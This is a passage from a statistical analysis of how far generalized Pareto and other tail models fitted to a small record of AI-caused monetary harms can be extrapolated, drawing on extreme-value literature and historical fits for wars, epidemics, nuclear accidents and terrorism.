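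In the example record, $1 billion is 40 times the largest harm. The calculation below adds targets of $250 million, 10 times the largest harm, and $25 billion, 1,000 times. Even $25 billion is only half the $50 billion threshold for societal-scale catastrophe in Trout and colleagues' insurance report.

### Sampling error at three targets

The table gives the annual frequency of harms above each target with ξ at its estimate of 0.8 and at one standard error either side. The rate is five exceedances a year and σ is $2 million throughout. The last column uses a ξ of 0.8.

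| Target | Extrapolation ratio | ξ = 0.44 | ξ = 0.8 | ξ = 1.16 | log(k/(np))/√k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 million | 10 | 0.0005 | 0.016 | 0.07 | 1.2 |
| $1 billion | 40 | 0.00002 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 1.5 |
| $25 billion | 1,000 | 0.00000002 | 0.00005 | 0.001 | 2.3 |

At $10 million, which is inside the data, the three fits give between 0.4 and 1.0 harms a year. At $250 million, the highest estimate is about 130 times the lowest. The factor rises to about 900 at $1 billion and about 80,000 at $25 billion.

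The error is asymmetric because, far into the tail, frequency falls in proportion to x^(−1/ξ), and 1/ξ changes more when ξ falls than when it rises by the same amount. At $25 billion, lowering ξ by one standard error divides the frequency by about 3,200, while raising it by the same amount multiplies the frequency by 26. A symmetric margin around the estimate of 0.00005 would therefore misstate the error in both directions.

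Holding σ fixed leaves out part of the uncertainty and distorts the rest. The errors in σ and ξ are negatively correlated, so the most likely σ under the large-sample formula is about $2.4 million if ξ is 0.44 and $1.6 million if ξ is 1.16. Using these values narrows the gap at $25 billion from a factor of 80,000 to about 45,000, which is not enough to change the conclusion.

The range would be wider if it included the error in σ for any given ξ and the error in the rate of five a year. The rate comes from only 25 events, so its standard error is about 20%, which is small beside the other errors. The range also covers only one standard error either way, which is much narrower than a 95% interval. At the upper end of the profile likelihood interval, where ξ is 1.9 and the best-fitting σ is about $1.3 million, a harm above $25 billion happens about once in 50 years.

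Small changes in ξ also have large effects this far beyond the largest harm. With σ fixed, the small-sample correction of ξ from 0.80 to 0.88 raises the frequency of harms above $10 million by about 10%, but it multiplies the frequency above $25 billion by 2.6, from once in 20,000 years to once in 7,800.

More data would eventually solve this part of the problem. If the GPD were exactly right, estimating the frequency above $1 billion to within a factor of two, with 95% confidence, would take about 1,400 exceedances. The same precision at $25 billion would take about 3,800. Ahn and colleagues found similar growth for exact power laws, where the number of observations needed to estimate a tail probability p rises roughly with the square of log(1/p). With simple counting, the number rises much faster, in proportion to 1/p. This difference is the main advantage of fitting a curve, but it depends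 on knowing the right family of curves.

### Error in the limiting approximation

The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem does not guarantee that a GPD fitted at one threshold stays accurate far above it. As de Valk explains, the theorem's limit compares quantiles whose exceedance probabilities differ by a fixed factor. The ratio of the threshold's exceedance probability to the target's is k/(np), where k is the number of observations above the threshold, n is the sample size and p is the target's exceedance probability. For targets well beyond the data, this ratio has to grow without bound as the record grows, so the theorem alone provides little support for the estimate.

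Extending the curve can give the wrong answer even without sampling error, as the lognormal distribution shows. For a lognormal quantity whose logarithm has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, one value in 1,000 is above 22 and one in a million is above 116. The limiting value of ξ is 0, so the theorem suggests attaching an exponential tail. An exponential tail that matches the height and slope of the true curve at 22 puts the one-in-a-million value at 67, which is 42% too low.

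*Asymptotic behavior of the extrapolation error*, by Clément Albert, Anne Dutfoy and Stéphane Girard, shows that the error is the remainder of a first-order Taylor expansion. If the analyst plots severity against log(1/p), an exponential tail is a straight line tangent to the true curve at the point where extrapolation begins. The error comes from the true curve bending away from this line, and over short distances it grows roughly with the square of the distance along the log(1/p) axis.

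How much the curve bends depends on the distribution. *Etude de l'erreur relative d'approximation des quantiles extrêmes* (Albert, Dutfoy and Girard, 2017) divides distributions with ξ = 0 into three groups. It assumes that the analyst fits a curve to the largest value from each block of m observations. The target probability is p = m^(−τ), so when τ is 2, blocks of 1,000 observations correspond to a target of one in a million.

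For the first group, which includes the exponential distribution, the relative error shrinks to zero as m grows, whatever τ is. For the second, which includes the normal distribution, it does so only if τ approaches 1, so the target can be only slightly rarer than one in m. For the third, which includes the lognormal, τ must also approach 1 fast enough. The limiting ξ is 0 for all three groups, so an analyst could not use it to determine how far the fit can be extended.

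*Extrapolation limits of extreme-value methods for return-levels estimation* gives a practical rule for deciding how far to extend the curve. The analyst sets the largest acceptable error, then uses the highest observations to estimate how far the curve can go before the error exceeds that limit. When the researchers applied the rule to flows on the River Rhône, they found that extrapolation was "greatly limited". River flows are physically simpler than AI harms, and their records are usually much longer.

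The approximation is more reliable if the true tail is a power law. *Asymptotic behavior of the extrapolation error* finds that the error of Weissman's estimator behaves the same way for all distributions with a positive ξ, without the split into three groups. De Valk also considers the GPD adequate in that case. But the example record isn't enough to establish that ξ is positive, because a lognormal sample often gives a positive estimate too.

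The threshold still has to be high enough for the tail above it to have the form the analyst assumes. Suppose harms above $1 million follow the example record's GPD exactly, and the analyst applies Weissman's estimator at that threshold. The Hill estimate of ξ would average about 1.28, as the threshold section showed. With that value, the estimated once-in-20,000-years harm would be $2.5 trillion, 100 times the true value of $25 billion, even though the tail does eventually become a power law with a finite mean.

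### De Valk's model for very small probabilities

De Valk proposes a different tail model for events much rarer than one in n. It measures distance by the ratio between the logarithms of two probabilities. On this scale, going from one in 100 to one in 10,000 is only a factor of two. If y is log(n/k) and z is log(1/p), the model is

log x = log u + g × [(z/y)^θ − 1]/θ

The parameter g sets the scale, and θ sets the type of tail. When θ is 1, the formula is the same as Weissman's and gives a power law. A θ of 1/2 corresponds to the lognormal's tail, and a θ of 0 corresponds to still lighter tails, such as the normal's. When θ is above 1, the tail is heavier than any power law.

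The choice of θ greatly affects the estimate at a distant target. Suppose the 25 exceedances are the largest of 1,000 recorded harms, and g is set so that every version of the model matches the example record's fit on the share of harms above $1 million and above $10 million. The once-in-20,000-years harm is then $1.1 trillion if θ is 1, $28 billion if θ is 1/2 and $2.5 billion if θ is 0.

De Valk compared an estimator based on this model with a standard GPD-based one in simulations. He drew 1,000 samples at each of 12 sizes, from 32 to 65,536 values, and estimated the quantile exceeded with probability 1/n², where n is the sample size. The AI example extrapolates a similar distance, since with 1,000 harms and a target of $25 billion, p is about 1/n^2.2.

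For lognormal data, the GPD-based estimates stayed too high even in the largest samples, while the bias of the new estimator quickly disappeared. For normal data, the GPD-based estimates were too low. Because the error can go in either direction, analysts can't correct for it by always adjusting the estimate the same way. Both methods did fairly well on two power-law distributions, but the new estimator's results varied more in small samples.

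That last result limits the estimator's use for AI harms. It uses only three of the ordered values in the sample, and de Valk thought it needed to be more accurate when data are few. He also thought it was too early to draw conclusions from so few examples.

His basic guarantee is also weaker than it may sound, because it concerns the ratio between the logarithms of the estimated and true probabilities. For a one-in-a-million event, a 10% error in the logarithm changes the probability by a factor of four. Stronger guarantees require further assumptions about the tail. De Valk and Cai (2018), in *A high quantile estimator based on the log-generalized Weibull tail limit*, developed another estimator from the same model, but still called estimating such small probabilities "a major challenge".

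### Lognormal and GPD fits to the same harms

An analyst can also see the problem by fitting a second model to the excesses for the same 25 amounts in the example record. The lognormal distribution, like the GPD, has two parameters. In its best fit, the logarithm of the excess in millions of dollars has a mean of 0.59 and a standard deviation of 1.57.

Its log-likelihood is −61.4, compared with −62.3 for the GPD. The data are therefore about 2.4 times as probable under the lognormal, which is too small a difference to choose between them. The two models also agree closely on the annual frequency of harms inside the data:

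| Harms above | GPD | Lognormal | GPD divided by lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.74 | 0.76 | 1.0 |
| $25 million | 0.26 | 0.25 | 1.1 |
| $250 million | 0.016 | 0.004 | 4 |
| $1 billion | 0.003 | 0.0001 | 20 |
| $25 billion | 0.00005 | 0.000000003 | 18,000 |

At $25 billion, the GPD gives one harm in 20,000 years and the lognormal gives one in about 360 million years. Both figures use the best-fitting parameters, so each model's sampling error adds uncertainty beyond this difference.

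Ahn and colleagues report a similar gap for data with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2. The probability of a value above 16.3, only 63% above the mean, was about four in a million under a normal distribution and about 1,000 times higher under a GPD fitted to the same data.

Waiting for more data would separate the two models very slowly. Five years without a harm above $250 million is only about 6% more probable under the lognormal than under the GPD. Under the GPD, the probability of seeing no such harm would fall to 5% only after about 190 years. More data on harms between $1 million and $25 million would also help, but formal tests have little power to tell a lognormal from a GPD with only a few dozen observations.

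An analyst could average the two models, but the result would depend mostly on the weight given to the heavier tail. If the lognormal gets 90% of the weight, the average frequency above $25 billion is still about once in 200,000 years, and nearly all of it comes from the GPD. The analyst can't determine the right weights from the data, so reporting only the average would hide the judgement used to choose them.

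The theorem also covers the lognormal, so in principle a GPD fit would approach the right answer as the threshold rose and the data grew. With only 25 harms on record, the threshold can't rise far enough for the approximation to hold, and the effect is much the same as choosing the wrong model.

The extended curve and the true tail differ when large harms come from a different process than the recorded harms. More exceedances would reduce the sampling error, and a large enough record would let the analyst raise the threshold and reduce the approximation error. But even thousands of losses between $1 million and $25 million would not reveal an upper limit at $5 billion or a cause of harm that has not yet produced an event.

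## Upper limits on harm and causes missing from the record

The GPD fitted to the example record gives a small probability even to a harm larger than the total wealth of the world, though real harms must have an upper limit. If the tail ends or starts to fall faster beyond the data, the extended curve overestimates the frequency of catastrophes. It can also greatly underestimate that frequency if a cause of harm is missing from the record.

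### Truncation

Truncation is a hard upper limit on severity. If W is what the severity would be without a limit, and T is the limit, then for any x below T

P(X > x) = (P(W > x) − P(W > T)) / (1 − P(W > T))

The subtraction has little effect while P(W > x) is much larger than P(W > T), so a truncated power law looks like an ordinary one until x gets close to T.

Insurers need this model because policies have maximum payouts and a flood can't destroy more buildings than exist. Albrecher and Beirlant give a version for events above a threshold t when W has a power-law tail. The share of these events that are more than y times the threshold is approximately

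(y^(−1/ξ) − (T/t)^(−1/ξ)) / (1 − (T/t)^(−1/ξ))

The ordinary Hill estimate, h, is too low for such data because the limit removes the largest events. To correct it, the analyst calculates R, the largest event divided by the threshold, and finds the ξ that solves

h = ξ − log R / (R^(1/ξ) − 1)

The limit itself comes from D, the odds that a severity without the limit would be above T. With k exceedances among n recorded events, the estimates are

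D = (k/n) × (R^(−1/ξ) − 1/k) / (1 − R^(−1/ξ))

T = t × [1 + (k + 1)/((n + 1)D)]^ξ

If D is zero or negative, the analyst treats the tail as unlimited, and the formula for extreme quantiles becomes Weissman's.

Albrecher and Beirlant also describe a test of whether there is a limit at all. For an unlimited power law, the values of (X/t)^(−1/h) lie roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so their average, A, is about 0.5. A limit lowers the average. The p-value is

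Φ(√(12k) × (A − 0.5)/(1 − A))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A small p-value is evidence of a limit.

For the 25 amounts in the example record, A is 0.47 and the p-value is 0.16, so the test does not reject an unlimited tail. If the analyst estimates a limit anyway, treating the 25 harms as the largest of 1,000, the formulas give a T of about $36 million and a ξ of 2.5. The formulas assume a pure power law, which the record follows only roughly. Even with a better formula, an analyst with so few harms couldn't tell a tail that ends just above the largest one from a tail that never ends.

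A more plausible limit of $5 billion would almost never change a record of 25 harms, because only about one exceedance in 13,000 is above that level under the fitted GPD. *Extreme value analysis for mixture models with heavy-tailed impurity* (Panov and Morozova, 2021) calls truncation "soft" when it is so remote that the expected number of observations beyond it shrinks to zero as the sample grows. The largest observations then behave as if there were no limit.

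Truncation is sometimes visible in data. Albrecher and Beirlant analyse Germany's annual flood losses from 1980 to 2013 as a percentage of the value of the country's buildings. On a plot of log loss against log rarity, a power law is a straight line. The German points start out straight but curve at the largest 15 values, and the fitted upper limit is 0.28% of the buildings' value.

That limit is an estimate from 34 annual totals, not a physical maximum, since far more than 0.28% of the building stock could be lost. It would be a poor guide to losses from a flood with a different cause, such as the failure of a large dam. Similarly, if recorded losses from AI level off at some amount, that may be because banks block larger transfers, and the limit would not apply to harms that don't pass through a bank.

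### Tempering

Tempering is a gradual change to faster decline. Albrecher and Beirlant multiply the power law by a second factor:

P(X > x) = c x^(−α) e^(−(βx)^τ)

Here c is a constant and α corresponds to 1/ξ. The parameter β determines where the faster decline becomes noticeable, and τ determines how sharp that decline is. The formula describes the smaller of two independent amounts, one with a power-law tail and one with a Weibull distribution, as if a second mechanism stopped some losses before they reached full size. In insurance, that mechanism might be closer inspection of the largest claims.

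Above a threshold t, the share of events more than y times the threshold becomes

y^(−α) e^(−λ(y^τ − 1))

The analyst can estimate α, λ and τ by maximum likelihood or by fitting a line to a plot of the ordered data with weighted least squares. In the second method, the analyst repeats the fit for different values of k and keeps the k that fits best.

Detecting tempering takes a lot of data, as Norwegian fire insurance claims show. Albrecher and Beirlant's fit to the largest 4,920 claims gives an α of 1.20 and a τ of 0.70. At ten times the threshold, tempering lowers the share of larger claims by only about 8%. At 250 times the threshold, it lowers the share by about 62%, so the expected number of claims that large falls from six or seven to two or three. If AI harms followed the same curve, a record of 25 harms would contain an average of 0.03 that large under the pure power law and 0.01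 with tempering, a difference too small to detect.

Both models change the limiting value of ξ in the theorem, to −1 for a power law with a fixed hard limit and to 0 for a tempered power law, whatever the exponent. So no harm with a real upper limit can have a positive limiting ξ. A positive estimate describes how severities behave over the range of the data and for some unknown distance beyond it.

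### The shadow mean

An infinite mean can't be literally true of a harm that has a limit. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, propose a way to keep the heavy-tailed fit and still obtain a finite mean. The analyst first sets the limit T from outside knowledge, such as a firm's total value or the world's population. Each severity y above the threshold u is then replaced by

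φ(y) = u − T log((T − y)/(T − u))

This transformation leaves u unchanged and moves T to infinity. It barely changes severities far below T. If T is $500 trillion, roughly the scale of the world's household wealth, a harm of $50 billion becomes $50.0025 billion, while one of $250 trillion becomes about $347 trillion.

The transformed severities have no upper limit, so the analyst can fit a GPD to them in the usual way. Reversing the transformation then gives the distribution of the original severities. Taleb and Cirillo call its mean the shadow mean, because it is not visible in the data. With s = σ/(ξT), the formula is

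shadow mean = u + (T − u) e^s s^(1/ξ) Γ(1 − 1/ξ, s)

where Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function. It gives a finite value even when ξ is 1 or more.

When a $250 million harm was added to the example record, the fit had a σ of $1.8 million and a ξ of 1.2, which makes the mean infinite. The table shows what happens to that fit if no harm can be larger than $500 trillion. There are 26 exceedances in five years, or 5.2 a year.

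| Tail | Above $1 billion | Above $50 billion | Above $100 trillion | Mean exceedance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | once in 43 years | once in 1,130 years | once in 640,000 years | infinite |
| Truncated at $500 trillion | once in 43 years | once in 1,130 years | once in 860,000 years | $190 million |
| Taleb and Cirillo's transformation | once in 43 years | once in 1,130 years | once in 700,000 years | $212 million |

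The limit makes the mean finite but barely changes the frequency of a $50 billion harm. For a power-law tail, truncation at T lowers the frequency above x by a fraction of about (x/T)^(1/ξ). Even a limit of $1 trillion, 20 times the target, would lower the frequency above $50 billion by only 8%. For deaths, with a ξ of 1.2, a limit of 8 billion lowers the probability of an event that kills more than a million people by less than 0.1%. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) makes the same point about epidemics, that when the upper limit is very large, "no model will be able to see the difference" between a bounded and an unbounded tail.

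The mean changes so much because it depends mostly on the most extreme harms. When ξ is 1.2, harms ten times as large are about 6.8 times as rare, so each tenfold range of severity adds more to the mean than the one before. In the truncated fit, 82% of the mean comes from harms above $50 billion. An average over any realistic number of years would almost certainly miss them. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) finds a similar gap in data on wars, where one of its shadow standard deviations is three times the sample standard deviation.

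Taleb and Cirillo prefer their transformation to truncation because it has no "cliff" at which the density suddenly drops to zero. In this example, with the same ξ and σ, truncation gives a lower mean than their transformation, although they state that it gives a higher one. The mean is higher than theirs only if every harm that would have passed the limit is counted as exactly $500 trillion, which makes the mean $229 million.

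The choice of limit matters more than the choice of method. If harm includes deaths, valued at $10 million each, the loss of 8 billion lives would come to $80,000 trillion. Using that limit raises the shadow mean from $212 million to about $500 million. For nuclear accidents, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, estimated an average cost of about $1.5 billion a year if the 2011 Fukushima disaster was the largest possible accident, and about $5.5 billion if one ten times as costly could happen. An insurer can take its limit from the maximum payout in its contracts, but for society as a whole the shadow mean depends largely on what worst case is assumed.

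### Processes that have left no trace

A remote upper limit hardly changes the frequency of a $50 billion harm, but a cause missing from the record could change it greatly. Suppose one in every 1,000 harms above $1 million comes from a second, far more dangerous process, and half of that process's harms are above $25 billion. The probability that a record of 25 harms above $1 million includes none from the second process is 0.999^25, or 97.5%. The analyst would almost certainly fit a tail to ordinary harms alone, which implies a harm above $25 billion once in 20,000 years, while the second process alone would produce one every 400 years.

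The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem does not prevent this error, because it describes the true tail, which includes both processes. As the threshold rises, the second process produces a growing share of the exceedances, and the GPD eventually describes its harms. But if nearly all of those harms are very large, they become the majority only above about $630 million, 25 times the largest harm in the record. Any threshold the analyst can use is far lower, so the fit describes the ordinary harms.

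Panov and Morozova show how this depends on the size of the record. In their model, a small share ε of events has a power-law tail and the rest have a lighter Weibull tail. If ε is fixed and the number of events n grows, the power-law events determine how the largest value behaves, as the standard theory predicts. But if ε shrinks as n grows, the largest value follows the limit for the lighter-tailed events when nε, the expected number of power-law events in the sample, stays constant, falls to zero or grows slowly enough. In reality, ε would not shrink just because a record got longer, but the theorem is a good description of an analyst's situation when the record is short, and in the example nε is only 0.025.

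The absence of such events does provide some information. If each of n independent exceedances has a probability p of coming from the dangerous process, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −log 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. With 25 exceedances, the bound is about 12%, so at five exceedances a year, the data are compatible with up to 0.6 events a year from the dangerous process. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 exceedances, or 600 years of data at that rate.

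Counting smaller incidents as well would not lower the bound on the annual rate. With ten times as many events in the same five years, the bound on p would be ten times lower, but the number of events a year would be ten times higher, so the bound on the annual rate would still be 3/5. Only a longer period would lower it, and only if the probability stayed the same throughout, which is doubtful when AI systems change so quickly.

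The figure of 0.6 AI catastrophes a year is an upper bound, not an estimate of the actual rate. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* discusses the same distinction for the risk that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Physicists had used the absence of certain astronomical events to bound that risk, but their evidence was also consistent with no risk. The paper suggests asking whether it would be acceptable to go ahead if the true risk equalled the bound. If not, the bound alone is not reassuring. A rate of 0.6 AI catastrophes a year would clearly be unacceptable, so a decision about AI would have to rest on other evidence.

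### Dragon kings and nuclear accidents

The physicist Didier Sornette argues that the largest events in many systems come from a different process than the smaller ones. *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009) proposes that some extreme events are even larger than a power law fitted to the smaller ones would predict. Sornette calls these events "dragon-kings". They are "kings" because of their size, like monarchs whose fortunes don't fit the distribution of their subjects' wealth, and "dragons" because of their unusual origin.

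The opposing view is that a power law reflects one mechanism operating at every scale. Wheatley and Sornette (2015), in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, describe how this view applies to earthquakes, where a large earthquake is just a small one that kept growing. Under that view, a future disaster is indistinguishable from a minor event at the start. A dragon king requires an additional mechanism, such as positive feedback, that amplifies certain events once they pass a critical point. Sornette hopes such a mechanism would also produce warning signs.

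Nuclear accidents are one of the main examples. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette compiled data on 174 accidents from 1946 to 2014 and estimated the cost of each, counting each death as $6 million. For 33 of them, they also had a measure of the radiation released, on a logarithmic scale where each additional point means ten times as much radiation.

Between 2 and 5 on this scale, the accidents followed a power law. But of the 15 accidents above 3.5, four were between 7 and 8: Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Kyshtym. The power law fitted to the smaller releases implies only about one that large. Wheatley and colleagues compared a single power law with a mixture that had a separate cluster for the largest releases, and the mixture fitted significantly better (p = 0.04). They suggest that above a level of about 5, a series of failures can make an accident uncontrollable.

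The evidence from costs is weaker. Tests of the three most expensive accidents gave p-values of around 0.1, and the team kept a single power law for most of its analysis. For accidents after 1980, the exponent was between 0.5 and 0.6, or a ξ of about 1.7 to 2. With a tail that heavy, a disaster like Fukushima is not surprising even without a separate process.

The journal version, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017), reports that Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 accidents. It also reports that after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the median cost of an accident fell by a factor of about 3.5, but the tail became much heavier. The preprint suggests that better safety controls may suppress moderate accidents without preventing the worst ones, although more complete reporting of small accidents could also explain the lower median. If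 AI safeguards worked the same way, a fall in moderate harms would wrongly suggest that catastrophes had become less likely.

*Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks* (Sornette and Ayoub, 2022) later studied a much larger set of accident precursors, events that could have led to an accident. It again found a power law with a separate regime for the largest events.

One good reason to doubt the statistical case, however, is that the result depends on the test and the sample. Wheatley and Sornette applied several tests to the radiation data. The mixture test gave a p-value of 0.01 for the top 15 accidents and 0.06 for the top 20. A test designed for dragon kings gave 0.13 and 0.33. They argue that the mixture test is the right one because the four accidents form a tight cluster, but an analyst who chooses a test after seeing the cluster is more likely to find a significant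 result.

Tests for outliers also depend heavily on the model for the ordinary events. Wheatley and Sornette showed this with samples of 30 values from a distribution with a somewhat heavier tail than the exponential. Half the time, a standard comparison did not reject the exponential. An analyst who therefore assumed an exponential tail would find false outliers in 30% to 50% of cases, instead of the intended 10%.

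Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, found the same problem in real data on insured losses from US catastrophes between 1990 and 2004. The three largest losses were from Hurricane Andrew, the Northridge earthquake and the attack on the World Trade Center. Two of them seemed to be outliers when compared with a Pareto distribution fitted to all the losses, but all three were within the 95% interval of a power law fitted only to the tail. They concluded that whether an event is a dragon king depends on the model.

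Sornette accepts part of this criticism. The 2009 paper says there is no single method for identifying dragon kings, and *Dragon-kings* (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012) calls the field delicate and difficult, partly because data are scarce.

The physical argument for a separate regime of extreme nuclear accidents is more convincing than the p-values, because reactor failures can plausibly become uncontrollable once several safeguards have failed. But these tests can detect such a regime only after exceptional events have happened. Without Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Kyshtym, the remaining 11 accidents above 3.5 would have given no sign of one. An analyst with data on only moderate AI harms could not use these tests to detect a separate regime either.

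### Perrier's threshold-crossing model

Perrier's paper on threshold crossings describes how a separate regime could arise in AI systems. A single number, a, represents a condition of the system, such as its computing resources or the intensity of attacks on its safeguards, and varies at random. While a is below a critical value c, the system stays near a safe state and the loss is zero. When a rises above c, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a distant one, with a loss that depends on how far it moves.

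One result follows directly from these definitions. A loss can occur only if a reaches c, so for any positive y

P(loss > y) ≤ P(a ≥ c)

If developers could identify such a parameter and keep it below c, they would limit the probability of catastrophes of every size.

Perrier makes a stronger claim in the main theorem, that for large y the loss exceeds y when a exceeds c + η(y), where η(y) shrinks to zero as y grows, and that the losses have a Pareto-like tail. Perrier assumes that η(y) exists, and the proof does not fully support the rest of the theorem.

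In one version of the model, the distance the system moves is a positive power of a − c. A larger loss then requires a to be further above c, so η(y) grows instead of shrinking. The tail of the losses also depends on the tail of a. For example, if the distance is proportional to √(a − c) and the loss is the square of the distance, the loss is proportional to a − c. If a has an exponential tail, the losses do too, and ξ is 0. The losses have a power-law tail only if a has one. Perrier allows for this by saying that the GPD follows "for a suitable tail" of a, but that condition assumes the shape of the tail, which is the most important result here.

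In the other version, the system moves further as a gets closer to c from above. If the loss is proportional to (a − c)^(−q), and a has a positive probability density just above c, the losses have a power-law tail with ξ equal to q. But large losses then occur when a is within η(y) of the critical value, whereas the theorem states that they occur when a is further away. It is also hard to see why an AI system just past a critical point would cause almost unlimited harm while one far past it would cause less.

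The paper does not specify what *a* would measure in a real system. Its model shows that a sudden transition can produce a heavy tail under some assumptions, but it does not show that AI systems have such transitions or what ξ would be if they did. If AI systems do have them, losses recorded before any system crosses *c* would provide no information about later losses.

### Evidence that small and large harms share causes

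The best reply to these concerns is that many large harms probably start the same way as small ones. A criminal can use the same cloned voice to steal $50,000 or $25 million, depending on whom it deceives. A fault in a widely used model can affect one company or thousands. If severity depends mostly on such circumstances, the same process produces both the recorded harms and the catastrophes, and extending the curve makes more sense.

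To support this reply, investigators would need to record how each harm happened as well as how much it cost. *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database*, for example, breaks down 1,250 nuclear events by features such as their origin, the chain of failures and the contributing factors. A similar database for AI could record what started each incident, which safeguards failed and what stopped it. If the same causes appeared in similar proportions among harms of $1 million, $10 million and $100 million, the case for a single process would be stronger. The example record is too small for this comparison, since only five of its harms are above $10 million.

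Events that start the same way may grow differently once they pass a certain size, which is how Wheatley and colleagues explain nuclear accidents. An analyst should therefore check whether the probability of further growth stays the same as harms get larger, as well as whether the events share causes. Far into a power-law tail with a ξ of 0.8, about 5.6% of harms above any given size are also above ten times that size. A percentage that rises with size would suggest amplification, and one that falls would suggest tempering or a limit. Knowing why harms stop growing would help more than the percentage alone. If most large frauds end because a bank employee notices them, a curve fitted to them may not apply to an attack that no person has a chance to stop.

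Near misses could provide evidence about harms larger than any that have occurred so far. If investigators found incidents in which all but one of the safeguards against a catastrophe had failed, they could estimate how often the last one fails too. That would connect small events to large ones through a known sequence of steps, without relying on the shape of the fitted curve. But some catastrophes may have no smaller version in the record. A list of fraud losses, however long, contains no information about how often an AI system will help someone build a biological weapon.

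## How fitted tails have fared for wars, terrorism, epidemics and financial losses

Researchers have fitted power laws and GPDs to several records much longer than the one for AI harms. Most of the fitted tails are very heavy, with a ξ above 1 for wars and epidemics. For some of these records, researchers have also fitted a tail to part of the data and compared it with events the fit did not use, which AI harm data do not yet allow. In these tests, heavy-tailed fits gave a reasonable probability to events several times larger than any they were fitted to. Some fits with a light tail or an estimated upper limit failed badly.

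### Tails fitted to wars and epidemics

In the 1940s, the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson argued that the death tolls of wars follow a power law and that new wars start at a constant average rate. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested both claims on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. A power law was a plausible fit for the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. Its density exponent was 1.53, which corresponds to a ξ of about 1.9.

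*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, by Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb, covers a much longer period. Its 565 conflicts since AD 60 include civil wars and mass killings by governments. A GPD fitted to the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths has a ξ of 1.5.

Many of these death tolls are rough. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, for example, range from 8 million to 36 million. But varying the tolls within their published ranges hardly changed ξ. When Cirillo and Taleb resampled the conflicts 100,000 times, fewer than 0.5% of the samples gave a ξ of 1 or less. Errors in individual tolls would matter more in a sample of 25 events.

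The evidence on epidemics is weaker. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb estimated ξ at 1.62 from 72 epidemics since 429 BC and concluded that the mean death toll appears to be infinite. But only about 25 of the epidemics passed their threshold of 200,000 deaths, the same number as in the example record. The standard error is 0.52, so a 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 2.6 and includes values below 1, for which the mean is finite.

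*Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) reanalysed the same epidemics and found that a lognormal distribution could explain them as well as a power law. A fuller reanalysis, *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020), reported that data simulated from a lognormal tail were indistinguishable from the real data. The choice mattered for forecasts of COVID-19, which was still spreading, because the lognormal tail gave a rough estimate of the expected final death toll, while the power law made it infinite.

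Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza now happens about once in 400 years. Their fit has a ξ of 1.40, so its mean is infinite too, although the return period may seem more reassuring. A return period depends only on the probability of exceeding one particular size, which is positive for any ξ above 0, while the mean depends on events of every size.

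Cirillo and Taleb counted total deaths, which cannot exceed the world's population, while Marani and colleagues divided deaths by the population and by the length of the epidemic, partly because the result has no fixed upper limit. Marani and colleagues used 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, left out any that vaccines or treatments had ended, and let the rate of new epidemics change over time. In their model, an epidemic like that of 1918 had a return period of 91 years at the time. The period is longer today because fewer epidemics start each year, but it would fall to 127 years if the rate of new diseases tripled.

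| Study | Events | Threshold | Exceedances | ξ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset | 95 interstate wars | 7,061 battle deaths | 51 | 1.89 | 1.50 to 2.54 |
| Cirillo and Taleb | 565 conflicts | 25,000 deaths | 331 | 1.50 | 1.26 to 1.74 |
| Cirillo and Taleb | 72 epidemics | 200,000 deaths | 25 | 1.62 | 0.60 to 2.64 |
| Marani and colleagues | 395 epidemics | 1 death per million people a year | 151 | 1.40 | 1.02 to 1.78 |

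The intervals in the table come from published standard errors or, for Marani and colleagues, from the large-sample formula. Their own 95% interval for the return period of the 1918 influenza, 332 to 489 years, is too narrow to use as a measure of overall uncertainty. They obtained it by randomly changing each recorded intensity by up to 50%, so it reflects errors in the historical data but not the small number of large epidemics. Moving ξ by one standard error in either direction, and adjusting σ to match, gives a range of about 260 to 710 years. (The journal published *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* in March 2023. The figures here are from the 2021 version.)

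The data they fitted did not include COVID-19, so it offers a small test of the model. Under the model, a pandemic of its intensity (2.5 million deaths a year) has a return period of 59 years, which implies a 29% chance of at least one in any 20 years. If the true return period were 200 years, the chance would still be about 10%, so one pandemic is weak evidence about which figure is closer.

### Fits that left out the attacks of 11 September 2001

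The deadliest terrorist attack in the RAND-MIPT database, on New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749 people. That is about 5.5 times as many as the next deadliest, a truck bombing in Iraq that killed about 500. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked how probable an attack as large as the one in 2001 would have seemed if that attack were left out of the data.

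Clauset and Woodard (2013) estimated the chance that at least one terrorist attack between 1968 and 2007 would kill 2,749 people or more, the toll they used for the September 11 attack on the World Trade Center. They removed that attack from the 13,274 deadly attacks recorded in those 40 years, resampled the rest 10,000 times and fitted a tail to each sample. The power law had a density exponent of 2.4, or a ξ of about 0.7.

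Reich and Porter (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, repeated the exercise with GPDs at three thresholds. The table combines both sets of results.

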